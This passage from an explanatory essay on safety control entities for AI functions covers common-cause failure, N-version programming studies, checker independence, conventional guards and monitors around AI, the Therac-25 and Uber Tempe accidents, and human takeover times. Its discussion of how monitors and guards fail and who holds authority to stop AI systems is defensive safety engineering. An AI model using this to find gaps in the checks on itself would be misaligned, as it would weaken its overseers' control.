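The rate of harm is eleven times higher, at about once a century. The 99% of dangerous commands unrelated to fog account for less than a tenth of that rate.

The 1% corresponds to what reliability engineers call the beta factor, or β. They normally use it for duplicated components, such as two shutdown valves on one pipe, where β is the share of one component's failures that also affect the other. If each valve fails at rate λ, both fail from a common cause at rate βλ.

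The next table repeats the calculation for other values of β and for a brake unit that is a hundred times better at handling the remaining demands.

| β | Harm per hour if the unit misses 1 in 1,000 other demands | Harm per hour if it misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.1% | 2.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

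With β at 1%, making the unit a hundred times more reliable reduces harm by only about 9%. Lowering β to 0.1% without changing the unit reduces harm by more than 80%. A second brake unit of the same type would hardly help, because the fog would blind it too.

β is hard to determine. IEC 61508 provides a checklist for scoring matters such as the design, implementation and operation of the channels, and engineers convert the score into a value for β. The checklist relies on general assumptions and deals with hardware, so it cannot show how often a learned planner and a radar both fail on the same pedestrian.

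Measuring β directly would take too long. To establish with 95% confidence that it is below 1%, the yard would need to observe about 300 dangerous commands and find that none had a cause that also blinded the brake unit. At 10⁻⁴ dangerous commands an hour, that would take 3 million hours, or about 340 years for one truck. Simulation can produce dangerous commands much faster, but only from causes that somebody thought to simulate.

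### Do separate teams make separate mistakes?

Developers can try to avoid shared mistakes by assigning the entity to a team that did not help build the AI function. Software engineers have long debated how much this helps, mostly in connection with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter accepts the majority's answer.

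*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Twenty-seven students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to decide from simulated radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor missile, and also output 240 intermediate results. Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared their results with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests. A difference in any result counted as a failure.

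The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. Independent failures at the same individual rates would have produced about 126 inputs with multiple failures.

The published counts of shared failures vary widely between pairs of versions. Version 8, from Virginia, failed 323 times. Version 20 failed 936 times, including on all 323 of those inputs, although less than one overlap would be expected by chance. Version 19 failed 264 times, but only once together with version 8. If version 20 had been used to check version 8, it would have been wrong on every input where version 8 failed, while version 19 would have been wrong on only one. Versions 19 and 20 were both written at Irvine under the same rules, so this difference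 could not have been predicted from how they were developed.

Many of the shared mistakes came from misunderstanding the mathematics. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the programs used. Others tested whether three points lie on a straight line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot to check for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson did not blame the specification, which an earlier project had helped to debug. The students had also named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest, which suggests that people working separately make mistakes in the same places because those places are difficult.

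Separate development still helped a good deal. The average program failed on about 7 inputs in 10,000, and the average three-version vote failed on about 4 in 100,000, roughly 17 times fewer. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on about 1 in a million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have underestimated its failure rate by a factor of nearly 40.

### The dispute over the experiment

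Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and several of his former students rejected the result. About five years after first presenting the experiment, Knight and Leveson quoted and answered their objections in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Knight and Leveson selected what to include, but the main points are clear enough to judge.

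The critics argued that the students had worked casually, with no required development method and too little testing, and that disciplined teams would have avoided most of the faults. Knight and Leveson replied that their programs had failed less often than the programs in the UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. They conceded that one of these comparisons might be unfair, because the UCLA inputs may have been unusually hard.

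UCLA also had a newer study of six programs, in which the teams removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. This doesn't establish that the programs failed independently, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, and the published papers contained no test for this. If anything, the UCLA teams had less freedom to differ than the teams in the 1986 experiment, because the UCLA specification was 64 pages long and prescribed algorithms, while the 1986 specification was six pages long and left the methods open.

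A NASA-led study provides better evidence on the point about discipline. Four universities produced its 20 programs using a development process close to UCLA's, and the programs did not fail independently either. John Kelly, one of the critics, was in the group that reached this conclusion. The study's report, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, explains that experience with hardware is a poor guide because duplicate parts tend to wear out at different times, but there is no similar reason to expect design faults to show up separately.

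The critics had a stronger case about scale, since all of these programs were small and students wrote most of them. Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to the problem they had used and never claimed that N-version programming doesn't work. Their result nevertheless held when Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to AI coding agents. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) reports 429 joint failures among 48 programs, compared with 115 expected by chance, although voting again reduced the average number of failures.

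More experiments might not settle whether two particular programs are independent enough. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that at the reliability levels aircraft need, no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the other arguments for independence are too weak for engineers to take it as given.

In all of these experiments, every team worked on the same problem. A safety control entity usually has a different and easier problem than the AI function, so there are fewer opportunities for it to repeat the AI function's mistakes. For the yard truck, this difference is probably a better source of independence than hiring a second team to write another planner. But some questions still arise in designing both the planner and the brake unit, such as how small an object can be and still be a person.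 The 1986 result is a reason to expect shared mistakes on those questions.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

A separate team may still report to the same manager, face the same deadline and draw on the same budget. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter from a review of the Space Shuttle's flight software, breaks the independence of software checkers into three parts:

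- **Technical independence.** The checkers took no part in development, form their own understanding of the problem and use their own tools. If they have to share a compiler or simulator with the developers, they should test it themselves, because a fault in it could hide errors in the software.
- **Managerial independence.** The checkers belong to an organisation outside the development programme. They decide what to examine, how to examine it and which problems to pursue.
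- **Financial independence.** An organisation outside the programme controls the checkers' budget, so the programme cannot divert their money before they finish.

Each kind of independence protects against a different failure. Technically independent checkers might notice that the truck's specification ignores people who kneel. But if the planner's project manager decides what they may examine, they may never see the specification. If he also controls their budget, he can end the review when it starts to delay the launch.

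The same chapter describes four common arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who does the checking | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | A separate organisation that reports to a part of the customer not involved in development | None of the three |
| Modified | A separate company, with direction and money from the same office as the developers | Financial independence and part of the other two |
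| Internal | A team in the developer's own company that reports to different managers | Financial independence and much of the managerial kind |
| Embedded | A team under the same managers as the developers | All three, apart from its members' own integrity |

The US Navy used the classical form for its Trident submarines, with one naval laboratory writing the software and another checking it. The Shuttle programme combined the modified and internal forms. The safety office at NASA's Johnson Space Center, for example, reported to the centre's director rather than to the Shuttle programme, but got some of its money from the programme.

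NASA's *SWE-141*, an entry in the agency's software engineering handbook, now names all three kinds of independence. It requires independent checking for human spaceflight and projects costing over $1 billion, among others. A project chosen for this checking does not fund or manage its checkers.

The US Air Force told the National Academies' committee that the further checkers are from daily work, the later their findings reach the developers. This delay matters more for a decision to stop a machine than for a review that takes months, because a fully independent person in another city might be too slow to help.

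### When the firm that profits also holds the stop

NASA's three kinds of independence apply to people who check software before anyone uses it. The same questions about independence arise once the system is running, because somebody sets the entity's threshold, decides when to switch it off and approves a restart.

Suppose the yard's manager earns a bonus for every trailer moved. He approves a bolder planner, which doubles the demands on the brake unit from 20 to 40 a year. Unnecessary stops also reduce the number of trailers moved, so he changes the brake unit from its middle setting to the tolerant one, and its probability of failure on demand (PFD) rises from 0.01 to 0.1. Missed demands rise twentyfold, from 0.2 a year to 4. Every component works as designed, and the truck and its brake unit may share no hardware. The bonus is the common cause, because it leads him to choose both a more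 dangerous planner and a weaker brake setting.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about AI companies. Like Perez, they distinguish the technical ability to stop a system from the authority to do so, and they hold that the people who decide also need information, independence and time. They argue that the organisation building or using a system cannot be the only judge of its safety. At most AI laboratories, they say, an outsider can ask, warn or publish but cannot stop anything.

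In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised third-party evaluators permanent access of the kind employees have. This could provide technical independence if the evaluators form their own view of the systems. Managerial and financial independence depend on who sets the evaluators' agenda and who pays them. Access also doesn't give them the authority to stop a model.

The decision of 27 June, when OpenAI's responders let a test run continue, shows the limits of the argument. OpenAI was running the test, receiving the alerts and deciding how to respond, which is internal checking at best on the National Academies' scale. But its account doesn't establish that commercial pressure influenced the decision. An outsider with the same alert and no rule for judging it might also have let the test continue. Rosenbacke and colleagues examined fifty older mechanisms, including football referees and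 missile inspections, and found that nearly all began as a single rule, but this finding doesn't show how much harm outside control prevents.

There are also good reasons to let the operating firm hold a stop. Its staff are on site and know the machine, and the firm usually pays for accidents too. The risk arises when the firm holds the only stop or can weaken it alone. The yard could let anyone stop the truck but require approval from someone outside the operations budget to loosen the brake unit's threshold or switch it off. Rosenbacke and colleagues give the example of a rocket launch, where a "no-go" from any station holds the countdown. Letting more people stop the truck leads to more false trips, since any of them might stop it needlessly.

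### Arguing independence cause by cause

ISO 26262 calls for dependent failure analysis, a search for single events or causes that could defeat the independence a design relies on. ISO (2018) covers the analysis in the ninth part of the standard. For the yard truck, engineers could proceed as follows:

1. List everything that the planner and the brake unit both use or depend on, including the weather, the maintenance staff and the specification.
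2. For each item, describe how it could go wrong and whether that could make the planner dangerous.
3. If it could, work out whether the brake unit would still stop the truck in time.
4. If the unit would not, remove the shared item, change one side so that it reacts differently, or estimate how often the cause occurs and include it in β.

Step 3 removes the flat battery from the list, because the springs apply the brakes without power. Mud stays on the list until the brake unit has its own sensor, preferably where the same splash won't reach it. Adding sensors isn't enough to remove the kneeling mechanic, who stays on the list until somebody corrects the specification and the unit can detect a person close to the ground.

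Engineers need an argument for each entry they dismiss, and others should try to refute it. Bloomfield and colleagues use "defeaters", which are explicit reasons why a claim might not hold. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false, while an undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt the support for it. Suppose the engineers claim that fog thick enough to blind the planner's camera does not blind the brake unit's radar. A record of the camera and radar both missing the same person in fog would rebut the claim. Evidence that the tests had used only thin artificial fog would undercut it, and the team would have to test again in thicker fog.

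Even if the claim is true, it covers only fog. "The brake unit is independent of the planner" stands for many such claims, each about a particular cause of failure, and nobody can check it without a list of those causes. Nobody can be certain that the list is complete, either. For example, if a maintenance worker cleans both sensors with the same oily cloth, the truck has a common cause of failure that no wiring diagram shows.

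## Hardware and conventional software in the role

A simple device has few parts that it could share with an AI function, so there are few common causes that could make both fail, and engineers can often test everything it does. More capable devices can detect more hazards, but they have more potential common causes of failure and are harder to test fully.

| Device | What it can detect | How it fails | How fully engineers can verify it |
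|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical interlock | The position of a part, such as an open gate | Parts wear or break, or somebody bypasses it | Completely, by trying every position |
| Relay circuit | A few yes-or-no conditions | Contacts weld shut, wires break | Every combination of inputs, and the effect of each single fault |
| Watchdog timer | A program that has stopped signalling | A broken program keeps signalling | The timer completely, but not whether the signal means the program works |
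| Safety-rated controller | Measured quantities and calculations based on them | A rule or setting is wrong | Every rule, but not every sequence of readings |
| Monitor program on a partitioned processor | Whatever a conventional program can compute from the data it receives | A bug, or a fault in the processor or operating system it shares | The program by review and testing, provided the partition holds |

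In the freight yard, a mechanical interlock could protect the mechanics. The same key operates the truck's power switch and opens the gate to the repair bay. The switch traps the key while the truck is on, so the truck must be off before anyone can open the gate. The interlock needs no electronics, but a mechanic with a spare key can defeat it.

Relays, which are electrically operated switches, can combine several conditions. A relay circuit might let the truck move only if the gate is shut, the trailer is locked on, nobody has pressed a stop button and the brake unit is sending its permission signal. A technician can test all 16 combinations of these four yes-or-no inputs in an afternoon. Engineers can also work through what happens if each contact sticks open or shut.

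A watchdog timer restarts a computer or cuts its power unless the program resets the timer at regular intervals. It can detect a missed reset, but not a bad decision by a program that is still resetting it on time. If an automatic routine performs the reset, it may keep doing so after the rest of the program has crashed. A timer that takes its clock signal from the processor it monitors may stop when the processor does.

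A safety-rated controller is a small industrial computer, often with two processors that check each other. It could run the brake unit's stopping-distance calculation. Ding and colleagues list the standards that apply to such equipment on machines, including ISO 13855, which relates the position of a protective device to people's approach speed and the machine's stopping performance. As with Ariane 5's duplicate units, the second processor protects against a failed chip but not against an error in software that both processors run. Attackers have also targeted safety controllers, so they have to remain independent during an attack as well as after an accident.

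Exhaustive testing soon becomes impossible for such a controller. If distance and speed can each take 1,000 values, there are a million combinations, which a computer can test in minutes. If the program instead uses the last five readings of each, there are 10³⁰ combinations, and engineers have to read the program and reason about it.

A monitor program can also run on the planner's own processor, in a partition with protected memory and guaranteed processor time. This saves hardware but adds the partition to the list of things to verify. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, count the mechanisms that enforce such boundaries among the hardest engineering challenges in computer science, and advise against home-made ones. They also break the verification of critical software into three tasks, which for the brake check would mean showing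 that:

- the specification, if followed, would stop the truck in time (intent)
- the program follows the specification (correctness)
- anything else in the program, such as unused parts of a mathematics library, does no harm (innocuity).

Software also fails differently from a relay. According to ISO/IEC, functional safety first concentrated on random hardware failures, then turned to systematic failures as software took over safety functions. Systematic failures have a definite cause and can be removed only by changing the design or the process behind it. Manufacturers can estimate how often a relay's contacts weld shut from experience with thousands of them. A wrong line of code has no comparable failure rate, because it fails every time certain conditions occur and never otherwise.

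### Backup, supervisor and redundancy

ISO/IEC's report on functional safety and AI describes three ways of arranging these devices and programs around an AI component. Egawa and Mariani (2022) explained them at a workshop, in *Functional Safety and AI technologies*, while the report was still a draft.

In the backup pattern, a detector switches control to a function that does not use AI when it detects unsafe conditions. The Simplex architecture works this way. The backup can perform worse than the AI, or even do nothing if that is safe.

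In the supervision pattern, the AI keeps control, but a supervisor restricts it to a safe subset of actions. Engineers can define this subset in advance or have the system compute it while running. On the yard truck, a supervisor might cap the planner's speed at 2 m/s between parked trailers without restricting the steering.

Redundancy combines the outputs of several machine-learned components, using a voter or some other method. Egawa and Mariani presented it as the choice when engineers have neither a backup nor usable limits, and added that it needs a safety reserve. They also listed ways to make the components differ, such as using different teams, training data, labelling rules, sensors and hardware. The N-version experiments showed that such differences don't guarantee independent failures, which is a good reason to consider the other two patterns first.

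A system can use all three patterns. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) applies them to an AI system for the control room of a hydrogen-refuelling facility. A monitor independent of the AI informs the operators, who can override the AI's output. The patterns are guidance rather than requirements, since the planned follow-up, ISO/IEC TS 22440, was still a committee draft.

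*AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies a simple monitor to an AI component that estimates how much charge is left in a car's battery. The monitor can block estimates outside a safe range, so engineers can assign the strict safety requirements to the monitor instead of the AI, but only if it can intervene in every type of AI failure. Otherwise, some of the requirements stay with the AI. This condition applies to both the backup and supervision patterns.

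The yard truck's brake unit measures only the distance ahead, so it cannot stop the planner from reversing a trailer into somebody. If the planner can reverse, the builders have to either show that it does so safely or connect a rear-facing sensor to the same brakes.

### The Therac-25: interlocks replaced by software

Between June 1985 and January 1987, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), gave six patients massive overdoses, some of them fatal. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) reconstructs the events from lawsuits and regulators' files.

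The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each. In X-ray treatment, the electron beam hit a metal target to produce X-rays, and a filter spread them evenly but absorbed most of them. X-ray treatment therefore needed about 100 times the beam current of electron treatment. If the machine produced that current with the turntable in the wrong position, the patient could receive a huge dose.

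AECL's earlier Therac-20 had independent protective circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, the company decided not to duplicate all of them and relied on checks in the control software. One programmer had written that software over several years, partly by reusing routines from older machines.

A 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors on the grounds that testing had reduced them. It assigned a probability of 10⁻¹¹ to the event "Computer selects wrong energy" without justifying the number.

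On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, the machine overdosed a man through these steps:

1. The operator typed "x" for X-rays by mistake, moved the cursor back up and changed it to "e" for electrons.
2. The program had already begun to set the machine's magnets, which took about eight seconds. During that time, it checked for edits only while setting the first magnet, so it missed the correction.
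3. A separate routine did pick up the correction and set the turntable for electrons.
4. The other beam settings stayed as they were for X-rays, and the software apparently had no check that would detect the mismatch.

The machine stopped with the message "Malfunction 54". Its radiation detectors had saturated, so the display showed an underdose. The operator pressed the key to proceed, and the machine fired again. Later simulations estimated the dose at 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the prescribed 180, and the patient died five months later. The same fault killed another patient at the centre within weeks of the first overdose.

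The Therac-20 contained the same software fault as the Therac-25. A physicist at the University of Chicago noticed that its fuses and breakers tripped as often as three times a week whenever new students started using it, and he traced this to the way they edited the settings. The fault was only a nuisance on this machine because protective circuits kept the beam from turning on. The two machines differed in other ways, but the comparison is still strong evidence for separate hardware, because the circuits blocked a fault that nobody knew about when the circuits were designed.

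The circuits had also hidden the fault, and AECL reused some Therac-20 routines in the Therac-25, which lacked those circuits. Leveson and Turner point out that software that has run safely in one system may not be safe in another. A safety control entity that works well can therefore hide a dangerous AI function, which is a good reason to investigate every trip, including apparent nuisance trips.

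The last accident, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, had a different cause. The program skipped its check of the turntable's position whenever a certain variable was zero. While the machine waited for the operator, the program repeatedly added one to this variable, which was stored in a single byte and could not exceed 255, so every 256th addition returned it to zero. On 17 January 1987, the operator gave the "set" command when the variable was zero. The beam came on with the turntable in a position meant only for aiming with a lamp, and the patient may have received 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86.

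The machine's software interlock relied on memory that the rest of the program could change. A switch on the turntable, wired directly to the beam's power supply, would not have depended on that memory.

Simple hardware can fail too. Three switches indicated the turntable's position, and a single broken wire could make their signal ambiguous. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL blamed one of these switches, redesigned the arrangement and claimed to have made the machine at least 100,000 times safer. AECL had been unable to reproduce the fault, and Leveson and Turner think software was probably to blame. Staff in Yakima later cited AECL's safety claim to explain why they had not suspected the machine when it first burned a patient there.

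In November 1985, Canada's radiation regulator asked AECL for an independent interlock on the turntable. AECL announced one in February 1987, after four more overdoses. It also added a circuit that bypassed the software and shut off the beam after one abnormally strong pulse. The original software had waited for three such readings, which took 0.3 seconds. The new circuit still used the machine's own radiation detectors, so it was not fully independent, but it could stop an overdose whatever bug caused it. An official at the US Food and Drug Administration could not rule out further bugs but was confident in the added safety features.

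Designers still replace hardware backups with software. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. Such a backup should count as software when engineers assess its independence.

### The case for conventional guards around AI

Bloomfield and Rushby argue for surrounding AI components with conventional ones that engineers can fully verify, because testing alone cannot practically provide the confidence that dangerous systems need. In aviation, a catastrophic failure should occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. If nothing is known about a system except that it has run for some number of hours without failing, it has only about an even chance of running that long again. Showing by testing alone that a system meets the aviation standard would therefore take a billion hours, or around 115,000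 years.

Aircraft makers understand a design well enough to argue that it contains no critical faults, and use tests to support that argument. Engineers cannot understand a trained network this well. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore want as little as possible to depend on it, and base the safety argument on a "guard", a component that checks the AI's behaviour as it runs and intervenes when necessary.

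The term "assuredly guarded" describes a system whose guards engineers have verified by conventional means and whose guards use no AI, either to perceive the world or to act on it. For example, a drone may be safe as long as it stays within a certain block of airspace. An ordinary navigation system can check its position, and an ordinary guidance system can steer it back, whatever the AI commands.

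If a system's guard depends on AI, the guard lacks assurance. The standard example is a self-driving car, whose guard must locate other road users, which conventional software can do only crudely. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that some systems will need AI in their guards, but they don't think testing or careful training yet provides enough evidence to rely on such guards alone.

Developers of language models often call their controls "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a longer paper on the subject, asks whether this idea is too simple and recommends drawing on safety engineering for more specific controls. The metaphor is misleading in at least one important way, because a program that filters a model's answers has to recognise the harmful ones, whereas a steel roadside barrier can stop a car without recognising it. The filter therefore has a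 probability of failure on demand (PFD) and a rate of false trips, and a developer who reports only that a model "has guardrails" has given neither figure.

### What a simple device cannot recognise

If the planner mistakes a person in a dark coat for a shadow, a guard that checks the planned path against the planner's own list of obstacles will approve a path through that person, because the person isn't on the list. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such a guard impossible to assure, even if its code is perfect.

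The brake unit does better because its distance sensor picks up an echo from a person but not from a shadow. But it can't distinguish a person from a drifting plastic sheet, or predict whether somebody at the side of the lane is about to step out. Detecting some hazards requires a system that can recognise people, read signs or predict what others will do.

Emergency braking in cars has similar gaps. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a classification of 5.9 million crashes by human drivers into 37 categories, many of which are not forward collisions. In tests by the American Automobile Association, existing systems had some success against rear-end collisions but none against sideways collisions at intersections. Bloomfield and Rushby also give the counterargument that the cause of a crash may not matter in the last second, when a car can only brake or swerve. That argument is persuasive for obstacles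 the sensor can detect, but the guard still has to choose the right response.

Designers can respond by narrowing the operating domain, the range of conditions in which the system is allowed to work. A driverless shuttle bus on its own track doesn't need to recognise cyclists. If the yard fences off a lane for the truck, any object in the lane is a reason to stop, and the brake unit no longer has to distinguish a person from a plastic sheet. The yard loses some space and has to maintain the fence.

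Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest dividing the domain into small parts, which they call micro-ODDs, each with its own guard. Radar and emergency braking might suit a car in slow traffic, while on a motorway the car would need to look further ahead and adjust its speed. This division reduces false trips, but the mechanism that selects the right guard needs the same level of verification as the guards.

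Another option is a separate sensor that detects objects without identifying them. In March 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle. Its sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading. A separate safety system that treated every solid object as a possible person would not have needed to classify her. It would still have needed to determine whether she was moving into the car's path, and to ignore the many harmless objects beside the road.

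A simple sensor that misses fewer demands therefore tends to cause more false trips. A cautious speed limit can make those trips less disruptive. When something unidentified appears within 10 m of the yard truck, the brake unit could limit the truck to 1 m/s instead of stopping it. At that speed the truck can stop in 0.75 m, and it would cover the 10 m in 10 seconds instead of 2.5. With the 1,000 false trips a year expected at the sensitive setting, the yard would lose about two hours annually, and nobody would have to walk over and reset the truck as long as the object moved away.

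At even lower speeds, a device with almost no perception may be enough. At 0.5 m/s, with the usual half-second delay, the truck stops in about 0.3 m. A switch at the front of a soft bumper half a metre deep could stop it before the frame reached anyone. That speed would be far too slow for the whole yard but might be acceptable inside the repair bay.

Designers can also put a more capable layer between the AI function and the simple guard. Nuclear plants have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within a safe range, and a shutdown system that engineers verify most strictly. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a similar arrangement for self-driving cars. If the main AI mistakes an obstruction for a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, a second AI system focused on safety might change lanes early enough that the emergency brake isn't needed. The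 second system is meant to make harsh braking rare. The safety case still depends on the brake, and Bloomfield and Rushby don't assume that the two AI systems fail independently.

None of these measures would help Nagy and Sivapragasam's delivery robot hand its package to the right person. The designers could change the task, for example by locking the package in a box that opens only with the recipient's coded card. A conventional circuit can check the code, but it cannot detect a stolen card.

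## A human operator in the role

A receptionist who knows the delivery robot's recipient would notice a stranger holding the stolen card. People can recognise dangers that nobody specified in advance, and this is the main reason to make a person the safety control entity. But a person near the machine only counts as the entity if all of these conditions hold:

- What they see and hear reaches them without passing through the AI function.
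- They have time to notice a danger, understand it and act.
- They can stop the system without asking permission.
- They have trained on the system, including the ways it fails.
- Their other work leaves them enough attention to monitor it.

An organisation can check an operator's authority and training in advance, because they change little from day to day. The time and attention an operator has available vary each time they need to intervene, and a stop button like the one the EU AI Act requires doesn't give them more of either.

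### The Tempe collision of March 2018

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, had a trained operator in the driver's seat. Her job was to watch the road and the driving system and to take over in an emergency. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

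| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Predicts that she will travel along the next lane | Still looking down as the car leaves a curve |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Still looking down |
| About 1 | | Looks up |
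| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
| 0.02 | | Begins to steer |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software had failed to predict the pedestrian's path because it discarded her earlier positions each time it reclassified her.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to take over during the pause, but the system did not alert her when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision, not merely to reduce the impact.

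The car also had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its system was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no rule for ranking competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash. Volvo later simulated 20 variants of the pedestrian's walk, and its automatic braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors, so these results may be optimistic, but when a British research centre re-enacted the crash with a dummy, the system also avoided the collision or greatly reduced the speed.

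With Volvo's system off and Uber's own braking suppressed, everything depended on the operator.

| Condition | On the night |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered information | Met. She had a clear line of sight, and streetlights lit the pedestrian's path |
| Time | Met for an attentive operator, who would have had 2 to 4 seconds to respond |
| Authority | Met. Braking, steering or pressing a knob would have given her control at once |
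| Training | Met. She had three weeks of training, which covered jaywalking pedestrians, and had completed the route 73 times |
| Attention | Not met. She looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, while her phone streamed a television show |

The estimate of 2 to 4 seconds is probably cautious. The NTSB appears to have subtracted the full 2.1 seconds that the car needed to brake to a halt, but a braking car covers only half the distance it would have covered in that time without braking. At 44 mph (19.7 m/s) and a deceleration of 9 m/s², the car needed about 21.5 m to stop, a distance it would cover in 1.1 seconds without braking. Full braking that began 1.1 seconds before impact could therefore still have prevented the collision, but the operator looked up about a tenth of a second later.

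Uber had made her inattention more likely and harder to detect. About five months earlier, it had removed the second operator from each car, which allowed it to run more cars. The remaining operator also had to record unusual events on a tablet. A camera filmed her, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. After the crash, Uber went back to two operators and installed a camera system that alerts the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds. It also cut its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 mph.

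### How long people take to respond

Researchers measure takeover time from a request to take control to the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies, has the largest set of results. According to *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a systematic review of 100 articles, the mean takeover times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and averaged 2.72 seconds. Liang, Calvert and van Lint also calculate an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers that four vehicle manufacturers reported.

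| Time until braking | Distance the yard truck covers first | Total stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s (automatic brake unit) | 2 m | 6 m |
| 1.14 s (manufacturers' average) | 4.6 m | 8.6 m |
| 2.72 s (average across studies) | 10.9 m | 14.9 m |
| 19.79 s (slowest mean) | 79.2 m | 83.2 m |

With a takeover time of 2.72 seconds, the truck travelling at its full 4 m/s would hit a person standing 6 m ahead more than a second before the operator braked. To stop within 6 m, it could travel at no more than about 1.9 m/s. Even that speed is optimistic, because most of the drivers in these studies received a request to take over. If the planner fails to detect a pedestrian in the truck's path, it won't issue a request, and the operator has to notice the danger before reacting.

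Liang and colleagues note that takeover times are usually skewed, with a long tail of slow responses, so a time budget based on the mean leaves many drivers too little time. Some of the variation comes from the time drivers need to understand the situation. In one experiment they cite, young drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to take over in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. Drivers put their hands back on the wheel about equally fast in different situations, so a sensor that detects hands on the wheel doesn't establish that the driver is ready.

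Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent, when they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment, and when the request came as a sound or vibration. Drivers using a handheld device or doing a visual task were slower. Yard managers could therefore give operators regular practice and an audible alarm, and ban phones. A longer warning helps only up to a point, because people may treat a very early request as a false alarm.

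Recordings from ordinary roads show drivers intervening without a request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver-assistance systems. They analysed 6,206 takeovers in which the driver was staying in lane or following another car. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver acted before the system disengaged.

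Taking over did not immediately end the danger. Wang and Zhou examined 2,031 cases in which the car was still closing on the one ahead when the system disengaged. In 78.5% of them, the shortest time to collision was lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. An entity's time budget therefore has to include the time until the person's braking takes effect. The recordings can't provide a probability of failure on demand (PFD), though, because every clip shows a driver who did take over.

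### Attention during long monitoring

People also get worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Norman Mackworth first studied this systematically in radar operators during the Second World War. *The vigilance decrement*, a historical review by Klein and Feltmate (2025), describes his laboratory experiments, published from 1948, in which people became less likely to detect brief targets as a session went on. *Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) calls this decline one of the most robust findings in cognitive psychology, but its cause remains disputed.

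Part of the dispute concerns what declines. Signal detection theory separates a watcher's sensitivity, meaning how well they distinguish targets from everything else, from their criterion, meaning how much evidence they need before they respond. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose an operator at the start of a shift stops the truck in 90% of dangerous encounters and 5% of harmless ones, which gives a d′ of 2.9. Three hours later, the operator catches only 70% of the dangers. If false stops have fallen to 1%, d′ is still about 2.9, and the operator has only become more reluctant to stop the truck. If false stops are still at 5%, d′ has fallen to 2.2, and the operator has become worse at recognising danger.

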